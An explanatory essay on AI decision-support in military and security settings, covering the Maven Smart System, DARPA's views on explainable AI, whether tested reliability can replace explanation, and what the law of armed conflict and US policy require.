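# Explanation, wider knowledge and world models in AI for security and defence decisions

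## How AI systems enter security and defence decisions

Armed forces, intelligence services, police forces and border agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to work through more data than their staff could watch or read. Most of this software consists of decision-support systems, which sort information, rank options or make recommendations for a person who then decides. Some of it also takes action, such as cutting an intruder off from a computer network or steering a weapon onto a target. Officials, lawyers and researchers have long wanted both kinds of system to provide more than a correct output. Their demands are easier to understand once the reader knows which part of a decision the software handles and what it computes.

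The American military's Maven Smart System is an unusually well-documented case. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts then typically spent sixteen-hour days searching drone feeds for tiny anomalies. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place and built the platform, which now has more than 50,000 users by Stanley's count. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how the platform works, drawing on public demonstrations and Palantir's unpublished documentation.

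### One decision from sensor to strike

Militaries call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain, and they divide it in different ways. Most versions can be reduced to six steps: detect, identify, nominate, approve, act and assess. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that campaigns over civilian harm, uses a fictional case to show where things can go wrong. In it, a truck pulls up at a disused community centre in a war zone.

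An image detector is a program trained on labelled pictures to find certain kinds of objects. Maven displays its results as yellow boxes around possible targets in live drone or satellite video. When the detector identifies something as a truck, the box means that the pixels resemble training pictures labelled "truck". It doesn't show who owns the truck or what is in the back.

Maven Smart System is mainly a data-fusion platform, which analysts use to see video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and people in the industry say the number has since grown considerably. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that before such tools people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

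In Airwars' story, the military's system detects a phone at the site, translates a text message from a dialect that the analyst cannot read, and matches the phone to a thirty-year-old man. A scoring model rates him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, which is the threshold for classifying him as a member. The translation contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure that gives the analyst three minutes to check the score. If the translation is wrong, it both makes the man look dangerous and reduces the time available to discover the mistake.

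Nomination means putting something forward as a candidate target, with the evidence for it. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, help with this. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, explains in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that they speed up the work around finding targets in imagery but do not find the targets themselves. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and pick out patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's model Claude was still powering these functions when CSIS described them in 2026, although the Pentagon had by then fallen out with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. CSIS said it was unclear which other company's model, if any, would become available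 in Maven.

A commander approves or refuses the strike. Maven also proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry it out, and the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel and send the order from the same screen. Afterwards, the sensor feeds are used to assess the result. They can show that the building fell, but whether it was the right building depends on the earlier steps. Checking again with the same detector will not establish that.

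An autonomous weapon carries out detection, identification and attack on board after launch, so human approval moves back to the moment when someone releases the weapon into a given area. Manson describes two American projects of this sort, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and an armed jet ski called Whiplash. She also reports that automatic target recognition on drones has disappointed so far, and that algorithms fed with images of Chinese vessels recognised a destroyer only some of the time. People involved told her this could be good enough in wartime, in a stretch of sea that civilian ships have had time to leave. That argument depends much more on the absence of civilian ships than on the quality of the algorithm, so it would not apply in a city.

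### How fast the chain runs

Manson is also the source of the best-known figures on Maven's pace. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says the system has more than 179 data feeds and could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 a day after. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles military imagery, gives the same fivefold gain, but in Manson's own book, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Five thousand a day is one target about every seventeen seconds around the clock, and the time available to review each one depends on how many people are reviewing.

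According to CSIS, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. They had struck more than 13,000 by the time Stanley testified in May. These figures don't show how many targets the system had identified correctly. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the evidence it offers is about output per person. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

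Manson, however, reports that an army artillery targeter who had been sceptical of the software came to accept it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each item. Automation bias is researchers' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output against other available evidence. One targeter's account cannot show how common this bias is among Maven users, though working at this pace could easily encourage it.

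The Pentagon wants to go faster still. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that on 25 June 2026 the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network, a project that will first be used for military decision-making and "predictive targeting". An agent here is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out a task in several steps. The Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) promises agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The project builds on technology from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra.

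According to the Department of War, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", so commanders make the final decision on the options they see. But the agents' filtering determines which of the day's findings become options, and a commander can hardly question an option that never appeared. Oversight of the agents is also a concern. A defence intelligence security official from outside the programme, interviewed for Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), was enthusiastic about the technology but conceded that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

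Much the same sequence of flagging, checking and acting is used away from the battlefield. Intelligence analysts use language models to translate, search and summarise. In cyber defence, US Army Cyber Command is assembling what its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, calls an "agent workforce" to secure, defend and attack networks. He says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that a human checks all of the agents' work for now, and that his staff review daily and weekly which tasks the agents may do alone. Police forces compare faces from cameras with watchlists and use crime forecasts to decide where to patrol. Border agencies score travellers and freight to decide whom and what to inspect. A mistake in these settings may lead to a wrongful arrest or a refused entry, but the person affected usually survives and can ask for an explanation.

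### What the software computes

The image detector and the language model are both neural networks. A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units, each of which takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. In an image detector, the first layer receives the pixels' brightness values, and the last produces a score for each kind of object the detector can report. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. During training, a program compares each answer with the correct label, works out which small changes to the weights would have brought the answer closer to it, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process with the next example, many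 thousands of times.

A language model applies the same method to text. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training on web pages, books and computer code makes these predictions good enough for the model to answer questions, and further training steers it towards answers that people find useful.

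Engineers call both kinds of network opaque. No one wrote a rule for recognising a truck that an engineer could look up. The network has only its weights, billions of them in a large language model, and each contributes to many different outputs. An engineer can read every weight and repeat every multiplication and still be unable to say which features of a picture determined the output. A language model will generate a reason for its answer if asked, but that reason is more text from the same process and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

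Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, bases a sceptical argument about agents on the fact that language models generate text token by token, with limited computation for each token. He starts from the time-hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science according to which computers can solve strictly more problems when they have more time. Washington Technology reports his conclusion that a model will inevitably produce falsehoods when a task needs more computation than its tokens provide. The theorem guarantees that such tasks exist, but it does not show that ranking strike options is one of them. A model can also draw on more computation by writing out long intermediate reasoning or passing a calculation to an ordinary program. The argument is still a reason to test agents on the actual task before trusting them with it.

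### DARPA's three waves

In 2017 John Launchbury, who then ran the information office of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, brought together the demands for explanation, context and a model of the world. He sorts AI into three waves in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*.

The first wave is handcrafted knowledge. Experts write down rules, and the computer works out what follows from them, as tax software does. Such systems reason well about the facts they receive, but they cannot learn and are poor at perception. In 2004, DARPA challenged teams to build cars that would drive themselves 150 miles through the desert. None got further than eight miles, partly because their vision systems could not tell a dark rock from a shadow. Five cars finished a year later, which Launchbury credits to the switch to machine learning.

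That switch belongs to the second wave, statistical learning, which includes neural networks. Launchbury calls these systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable" because they repeatedly do well and then produce something bizarre. In one of his examples, an engineer added a carefully computed distortion to a photograph of a panda. People saw no change, but the recognition system now identified the animal as a gibbon with 99 per cent certainty.

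Launchbury hoped for a third wave, contextual adaptation, in which systems would build "explanatory underlying models" of the things they perceive. Handwriting illustrates the idea. A second-wave system needs 50,000 or 100,000 examples to read digits well. A system with a model of how the hand moves when it writes a 4 or a 9 could work out which movement best accounts for the marks on the page, and might learn from one or two examples. The same model would supply the reason for the answer. Launchbury's demands for explanation, a grasp of context and further reasoning went together because all three would draw on a model of how things come about. He also wanted a system that could justify the label "cat" by pointing to ears, paws and fur, whereas a second-wave system could only report that "cat" had the highest probability.

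In September 2018, DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in new and existing programmes. A separate programme on explainable AI, XAI, was already running. According to the announcement, second-wave systems depend on large amounts of good training data, "do not adapt to changing conditions, offer limited performance guarantees", and cannot explain their results to users. AI Next aimed for systems that explain their actions and reason with common-sense knowledge (DARPA, *AI Next Campaign*). DARPA now lists the campaign as complete.

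Some of these limits no longer hold. Launchbury judged that second-wave systems had minimal ability to reason and could not carry knowledge from one field into another, but language models now do both. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* cites test results in which Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts. Data requirements have also changed, since a language model can take on a new task from a written instruction, although only after training on an enormous amount of text. Image detectors have changed less. Bateman and Manson recount that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks, and the team had to collect new imagery and get the algorithms retrained overnight.

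That episode also bears on adaptation to changing conditions, where DARPA's complaint largely still holds. A language model can use new facts that someone gives it, but neither kind of network reliably indicates when its training no longer fits. "Individually unreliable" also still holds, since the same Mythos model failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Guarantees of performance remain limited, and doctored inputs can still fool image recognition. The complaint about explanations needs rewording, because language models now explain themselves fluently when asked, but it remains unclear whether those explanations are true.

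Most of this progress came from scaling up second-wave methods with more data and computing power. Public accounts of Maven do not mention systems built around an explicit explanatory model, of the kind Launchbury imagined. Researchers disagree about whether large networks form something like such a model during training.

The three remaining demands are for explanation, wider knowledge and a world model. To meet the first, anyone who uses, reviews or is affected by an output must be able to get a true answer about why the system produced it, or why it did not produce another. To meet the second, the system must use relevant information from beyond the immediate data, such as what a building was used for last year and who is in it today. To meet the third, it must be able to predict how a situation will change, including in response to its own actions and to an opponent who is trying to defeat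 it.

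## What an explanation is, who needs one, and whether reliability could replace it

An explanation answers a particular person's question about why a system produced one output or did not produce another. Officials and companies often use the word more loosely, and some disputes over explainable weapons are really about what it means. An invented example can help distinguish these meanings. A drone films a lorry parked at the edge of a wood, and an image detector labels it a mobile missile launcher, with a score of 92 per cent. The lorry is actually taking a concrete drainage pipe to a building site.

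Transparency is the broadest of the words that people confuse with explanation. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, predictability and reliability among the dimensions of transparency. A manufacturer that opened its code and training pictures to inspectors would be transparent, but this would not help the operator understand why the system drew the box around the lorry. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model computes its outputs. It is high for a list of ten rules and very low for a large neural network.

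Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model version and human actions led to a decision. Good records might show which frame of video the detector processed, which version was running and which sergeant accepted the result, but not why the score was 92 per cent. A justification is a reason to think that the output is right or that acting on it is acceptable. "Launchers carry a long cylinder, and an informant saw one nearby" could be a reasonable justification for the flag even if the detector had mostly responded to the trees. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) warns that soldiers who have seen a system do well may come to treat its explanations as justifications, and then miss the flawed ones.

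### "Why this?" and "why this and not that?"

These two questions can have different answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the detector has only two labels and adds points to each label's score based on what the picture contains.

| What the picture contains | Points for "launcher" | Points for "goods lorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy wheels and chassis | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Long cylinder on the back | 2.0 | 1.0 |
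| Trees close by | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 3.0 |

"Launcher" leads by d = 2.5 points, which a standard formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), converts to the score of 92 per cent.

If the operator asks why the detector chose "launcher", the chassis and the cylinder contribute the most points. If she asks why it chose "launcher" and not "goods lorry", the chassis is irrelevant because it adds the same number of points to both labels. The cylinder accounts for 1.0 of the lead and the trees for 1.5, so the trees matter most, although they have nothing to do with missiles. Without them, the lead shrinks to 1.0 and the score to 73 per cent, and a system that flags only scores above 80 would have ignored the lorry. A real network's calculation does not separate so neatly into contributions from each feature, and the methods that try to recover those contributions are approximate.

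Both questions are about one output, but users also want to know how a system behaves in general. David Gunning, who ran DARPA's explainable AI programme, lists both kinds of question in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017). He says a user should be able to find out why the system did something and why it did not do something else, and should also learn when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors. An operator who gets a perfect explanation of each of a thousand flags may still not know how the detector performs near woodland.

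Gunning's plan for measuring explanations reflects this. Besides asking users whether an explanation was clear, evaluators were to check whether users could predict what the system would do next, recognise its weaknesses and make better decisions with it. In one of his test problems, which resembles the lorry case, an analyst searches a large amount of video, the system picks out two trucks that seem to be loading something, and the analyst decides whether to report them. A team at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN planned to explain such findings in words, by highlighting parts of the image, by presenting similar past cases and by arguing against the alternatives. Only the last of these methods directly addresses the question "why not that?"

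### Source, depth and scope

Gunning's list classifies questions, while the computer scientists Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, classify the answers along three dimensions. Their classification is meant to let a buyer specify which kind of answer an application needs and check whether a given technique can provide it.

Source is where the explanatory information comes from. An introspective explanation draws on the same process that made the decision. A post-hoc rationalisation comes from outside that process, for instance from a second program that watches the detector's inputs and outputs and constructs an account to fit them. Many different accounts can fit a single decision, but only one matches what happened inside. If the detector has usually flagged vehicles with long loads, the second program might report "long cylinder" for the lorry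 and never mention the trees. The operator may be unable to tell which kind of explanation she is getting. Sheh and Monteath treat source as a continuum, and note that a complete printout of a network's weights and activations would technically be introspective but no use to anyone.

Depth is how far back the explanation goes. At the shallow end, an attribute explanation covers how the model used a particular picture. It may only identify what counted, as a heat map does when it highlights the pipe and the trees, or it may also show how those things counted, for example by reporting that the detector would not have flagged the picture without the trees. A model explanation goes back to how the detector came to work this way. Perhaps most of the launchers in its training pictures were hidden at the edges of forests, while most of the lorries were on roads. Sheh and Monteath thought in 2018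 that researchers had largely forgotten this kind of explanation. In their example, a military robot mistakes a turtle for a weapon, and the people in charge want to know where else it will make the same mistake, which a heat map of the turtle will not help them much to predict.

Scope is whether the explanation covers particular decisions or the system's behaviour more widely. Sheh and Monteath call the narrow kind "justification", an unfortunate word, since such an explanation doesn't show whether the decision was justified. They call the wide kind "teaching". A tester might ask to see other pictures that the detector treats as similar to the lorry, or ask how much shorter the pipe would have to be before the label changed.

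They also warn against assuming that a model is explainable because someone can trace every step. A decision tree is a chain of if-then tests, and in its usual form each test compares one quantity with a fixed number. Such a tree can learn a boundary like y = x, or "the load is longer than the cab", only as a long staircase of rules. A person reading hundreds of separate rules about load and cab lengths would probably never notice that together they simply compare the two.

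### Five people and one lorry

The operator has perhaps a minute to decide whether to pass the flag on. A short contrastive explanation suits her best: the pipe and the trees produced the label, and without the trees there would be no flag. From this she knows to zoom in on the load. An account of the training data would be true and interesting, but she has no time for it.

In their legal study *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) strongly criticise opaque weapons, but they concede that a commander deciding whether to strike cannot realistically learn how the algorithm works unless an expert is standing next to him. They think he needs a reasonable understanding of how it will perform in the situation at hand.

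The 92 per cent doesn't give him that. Suppose that 10,000 lorries use the roads in the area and ten of them are launchers. The detector catches all ten and wrongly flags one ordinary lorry in a hundred, so ten of its about 110 flags are right. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy, but the chance that this flag is a launcher is one in eleven. The commander needs to know that chance, along with any evidence that doesn't come from the same picture.

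The legal adviser wants to know what the commander's belief rests on, because the law requires the commander to verify the target. Scott Sullivan, who teaches at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information lay behind the recommendation and how the system weighed it. Good records can establish what the information was, but only an explanation can show how the system weighed it. In the lorry case, records might reveal that the "independent" report of a launcher nearby came from an analyst watching the same drone feed.

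The tester works months earlier and has time for long answers. He wants the wide scope and the full depth, so he asks whether the detector relies on trees in general, which training pictures caused this, and whether new pictures would cure it. His findings must also reach the people who will use the system. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the reviews they cite, one of the main causes was that developers had paid too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses during design. The operators therefore never heard of weaknesses they could have guarded against.

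The investigator arrives after the strike, when the lorry driver is dead. She needs the records to establish who did what, and she needs an introspective explanation, because an invented but plausible story could clear the wrong person. Sheh and Monteath contrast this with a service robot that takes the long way round a building, where they suggest that an explanation the user finds easy to accept may be better than the true one. She also has to find out whether other units are running the same version of the detector that night.

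No single explanation could do all of this. One short enough for the operator leaves out the training data, which the tester needs to start work. One that reassures the commander about the overall error rate doesn't explain the particular case the investigator is examining. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: What Do You Need to Know?*, a study of defence and security applications, also found that one explanation cannot meet the needs of people in different roles. Mohan (2022) reports in *Managing Expectations* that Sweden's defence research agency planned for these different needs in a 2020 project, which aimed to give soldiers a working picture of how a system behaves, specialists an insight into the tactics it has learned, and developers a way to find faults before deployment.

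### The argument against opaque systems

Some people argue that opaque systems should not inform decisions to use force. Their reasoning is roughly that using a system responsibly requires understanding it, that understanding it requires an explanation of its outputs, and that opaque systems cannot provide one.

Few people defend the argument in so bare a form. Kwik and Van Engers come close when they conclude that a state arguably cannot use fully opaque weapons and still meet all its legal obligations, but their analysis covers physical weapons and expressly excludes purely digital decision-support systems. In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the campaign group Article 36 calls for a legal requirement of explicability, which it says would prohibit certain kinds of weapon. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, extends the worry to software that only advises.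 In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he asks whether an unexplained output taints the decision of a human who relies on it. He doesn't settle the question, but he thinks commanders may generally assume that the systems their state issues are lawful within the limits the state has set.

Wood accepts that responsible use requires understanding, but only in the modest sense of knowing when a system will work and when it won't. Anti-radiation missiles, for instance, home in on radio signals from radar stations and jammers. They contain little or no AI, and a soldier can use them properly without being able to explain them. A companion article, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, adds that such missiles generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. A missile launched where both are present may well hit a civilian one, but anyone familiar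 with the missile could have predicted that.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) sets a higher standard, that AI should do what people expect of it and for intelligible reasons. He also points out that nobody can know in advance exactly what an autonomous drone will do in an unmapped network of tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and that the useful question is what the drone will do given what it meets. This seems right, but answering that question takes a good deal of work. To predict what the detector will do with a pipe lorry beside a wood, someone must first have discovered that trees affect it.

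Wood mainly attacks the claim that understanding requires explanation. He compares an opaque system to a combat dog. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it for years can predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who knows more about dogs in general. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, but that describing them to a stranger would do little good. A stranger told that Buddy sniffs faster when he has found food would have to ask, "Faster than what?" Wood therefore thinks armies should give each system a dedicated handler and train the two together.

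Wood's example shows that people can understand a system that doesn't explain itself, but it doesn't show that they can do without reasons. His six kinds of sniffing are sorted largely by reason, such as looking for food, having smelled another dog, or wanting to roll in something. Wood also says that why the dog is sniffing determines what the owner ought to do. The owner does know why Buddy is sniffing, because he has worked it out from long acquaintance instead of being told.

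It would also be hard in practice to know Maven as a handler knows a dog, because Maven can change much faster. When its detectors failed in the Ukrainian snow, engineers retrained them overnight. A feel for the old version might mislead a user about the new one. Maven also has more than 50,000 users, few of whom can have the sort of relationship with it that Wood has with Buddy.

Wood also argues that explanations may do harm during operations. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier produced one heat map of its evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky and another of its evidence that the same picture showed a flute. The two maps looked nearly the same. An operator who saw only the husky map would have taken it as a sign that the classifier was working properly. Fuller explanations would avoid this, but soldiers may lack the time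 to read them or the engineering training to follow them.

Wood also fears that commanders will let poorly trained people run a system because it explains itself, and that explainability will become a formality before deployment. These worries are sensible, but he supports them with reasoning and examples, not experiments on soldiers. His historical example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork between crew, machine and other units, and says an explainable system would not have prevented the shootdown. Even if he is right, the case shows only that explainability is not enough to prevent such mistakes.

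The value of an explanation also depends on whether anyone is there to receive it. Wood concludes that explanations have no value while a weapon operates without supervision, because nobody can read its reasons until the mission is over, and a list drawn up beforehand of everything that might influence it would be too long to use. He accepts that explanations are valuable to designers before a mission and to troubleshooters afterwards. Wood agrees with Kwik and Van Engers on this more than their conclusions suggest. They all want most of the explaining to be part of technical work outside missions, and they all want the person in the field to have reliable expectations.

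The remaining premise, that opaque systems cannot supply explanations, is too sweeping. Sheh and Monteath trace much of the disagreement about neural networks to people having different kinds of explanation in mind. Networks can already indicate which parts of a picture counted towards a decision, but they do not readily provide an introspective account or one that goes back to the training data. Sullivan is more pessimistic. He separates opacity caused by secrecy, by users' ignorance of the technology, and by a mismatch between how networks compute and how people think. Security clearances and training can reduce the first two, but he regards the mismatch as fundamental. Kwik and Van Engers treat opacity as a matter of degree and confine their legal conclusion to completely opaque systems. That conclusion is easier to defend, but it excludes fewer systems, because most detectors allow at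 least some probing. The value of that probing depends on whether the resulting explanations are true of the model.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

A good test record is the most serious alternative to explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain, and few people would call them reckless. They knew that it worked, at what dose and for whom. An army could treat the detector the same way. It would run the software on thousands of pictures with known contents, count the mistakes in woods, deserts and towns, and tell commanders where they may use it.

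People also make judgements they can't explain. Kwik and Van Engers compare a soldier's sense that an approaching civilian is dangerous to riding a bicycle, which people learn by practice and can't put into words. Armies routinely rely on such intuition. Boothby accepts that humans err, but suggests that others can identify, understand and learn from their errors, whereas with AI it may be impossible to find out in time what went wrong.

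The difference may be smaller than he thinks. A soldier can't relive a bad decision, but testers can show a saved copy of the detector the same frame repeatedly, with the trees painted out or the pipe shortened, if somebody kept the frame and the model version. The difference in scale is harder to dismiss. One soldier's bad hunch affects that soldier's decisions, while every copy of a detector has the same weakness, and several units may be using it at once.

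Critics of the reliability view reply that war is a bad place to gather a test record, partly because some events are rare. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and nobody has 3,000 pictures of pipe lorries beside woods. At the 5,000 targets a day that Manson reports for Maven, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still mean five mistakes a day.

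An enemy also reacts to the system. If he works out that the detector associates trees with launchers, he can park his launchers in the open, or leave pipes at the edge of a wood to draw fire. The test results then show only how well the detector worked before he adapted. Aspirin doesn't have this problem because pain doesn't adapt to it, but bacteria do become resistant to antibiotics, and doctors have had to abandon drugs with excellent trial results for that reason.

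Conditions change even when an enemy does nothing to change them. UNIDIR (2021) warns that autonomous systems will not always perform in the field as they did in testing, and will fail in ways that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the related example of a rifle that jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often when the marine using it keeps it clean. Reliability therefore depends on the task, the place and the user. The paper uses this to argue against blanket bans, since an army can restrict a system to the conditions in which it works. But it also means that test results from one place are weak evidence of performance in another, and gathering new results takes time. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states which feel threatened by a rival's weapons may rush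 their own into service without enough testing.

Boothby raises probably the best objection. A system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. If every launcher in the test pictures stands near trees and no lorry does, a detector that relies on the trees will get a perfect score. More tests of the same kind would only increase confidence in it. A true explanation of a handful of outputs would expose the problem, and the tester would then know to photograph lorries in woods.

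This suggests that explanation and testing are poor substitutes for each other. Testers use explanations to decide what to test, then use the results to check whether the explanations were right. Neither has to be perfect. Kwik and Van Engers note that the law of war has never required a weapon to be 100 per cent accurate, and that no weapon ever has been.

### Which decisions favour which side

Reliability has a stronger case than explanation where there are many similar situations to test on, mistakes soon come to light, and an explanation would arrive too late to help. Shooting down incoming missiles is the obvious example. Wood adds combat between fighter jets, where he thinks there is much less risk of hitting the wrong target. Cutting a suspicious laptop off from an office network is another example, because the defenders will soon learn of a mistake and can reconnect the laptop. The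 case is weaker when airliners or friendly aircraft share the sky, as the Vincennes and Patriot incidents showed. Even then, thorough testing and better-informed crews would probably help more than a pop-up explanation.

The lorry case falls in between. In an empty desert with no civilian traffic, a commander could reasonably rely on a detector with a good record there. On a road that building firms use, the critics have the stronger case. Someone should find out what the detector responds to before anyone relies on it, and someone should confirm the target from a separate source.

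The case for explanation is much stronger where there are no known correct answers to test against. Testers can count how often a detector mislabels lorries by checking the lorries themselves, but they can't score a system in the same way on whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Sullivan points out that this judgement means balancing two different kinds of thing, and that the advantage of an attack changes with the wider campaign. A claim that software gets such judgements right 98 per cent of the time would have no clear meaning. The most a commander could do is examine the considerations that went into the recommendation, so he has to be able to see them.

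Reliability also cannot replace an explanation when a decision is about a particular person who is entitled to challenge it. If border officers turn a traveller away, telling her that the system is usually right does not help her challenge the decision. If they tell her that it matched her to someone else's photograph, she can prove who she is.

Boothby suggests that a state's decision to go to war, or to use a nuclear weapon, may call for complete confidence, a ten on a scale from zero to ten. No government can build a test record for such decisions. An explanation of a network's output wouldn't provide complete confidence either, so the people deciding would have to reach the same conclusion from evidence they can examine themselves.

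## What law and official policy require

The rules on military AI come from treaties and statutes, armed forces' own directives, and non-binding principles that governments have announced. A state that breaks a treaty violates international law, and its soldiers may face trial. A directive binds everyone in the organisation, but the officials who issued it can usually waive or rewrite it, and outsiders can rarely sue over it. A government that ignores its own principles mainly risks embarrassment.

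For armed forces, the demand that AI be explainable comes almost entirely from directives and principles. Treaties regulate what commanders must know and do, so lawyers have to work out what that implies for the software.

### The law of armed conflict

The main treaty on how to conduct attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Four duties matter most here.

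| Duty | What it requires | Reasons, or only a sound result? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Article 48) | Direct attacks only at military objectives | Mostly a sound result |
| Proportionality (Article 51) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated | Reasons |
| Precautions (Article 57) | Do everything feasible to verify the target, limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Reasons, or at least evidence that someone can check |
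| Weapons review (Article 36) | Before adopting a new weapon, determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances | Mostly test results |

None of these articles requires software to explain its outputs. If a detector picked out only missile launchers, a commander who relied on it would be directing his attacks at military objectives, even if nobody knew how it worked. But real detectors make mistakes, and the protocol requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker can apply these rules only if he knows how doubtful the identification is. In the case of the lorry with the drainage pipe, the detector gave a score of 92 per cent when the chance that it was right was one in eleven. Distinction therefore depends less on explanation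 than on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect before the attack, even if the actual harm turns out to be greater or smaller. A reckless attack is still unlawful if the building happened to be empty. In the Galić case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. A commander can answer that question only by giving reasons. If software estimated that two civilians would be in a building, he would need to know whether that figure covered the people who sleep there or the people who work there, and what time of day it was based on. A good average record for such estimates would help him, but it would not show whether relying on this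 one was reasonable.

The duty to verify a target is a duty to make an effort, so an attacker who skips the checks breaches it even if they happen to be right about the target. The attacker needs something to check the target against. This may be good records or, where the case for the target rests on how the software weighed the evidence, an explanation. How much checking is "feasible" depends partly on the time available, so an army could reduce what the duty requires by speeding up its own procedures. Lawyers would probably object to that if nothing about the target was urgent.

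Weapons review is the legal requirement that comes closest to the reliability argument. Reviewers want to know how a weapon will behave in the conditions in which the state intends to use it, and testing can show most of that. Explanation helps mainly by revealing conditions the testers forgot. States disagree about whether decision-support systems need such a review, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and software that ranks targets doesn't obviously qualify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is a weapon system in its own right and should be regulated as one. On that view, Maven would need a weapons review just as a missile does.

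### American policy from 2020 to 2026

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The deputy defense secretary reaffirmed them in the Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible AI at the U S Dept of Defense* (2021). The "traceable" principle applies to all of the department's AI, including software that only advises. It requires relevant staff to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, and to be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. An investigator could use this to find out which pictures the manufacturer of a vehicle detector trained it on. But the principle doesn't mention keeping a record of which frame of video the detector processed on a given morning or who accepted the result, and it doesn't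 require anyone to be able to say why the detector flagged a particular lorry.

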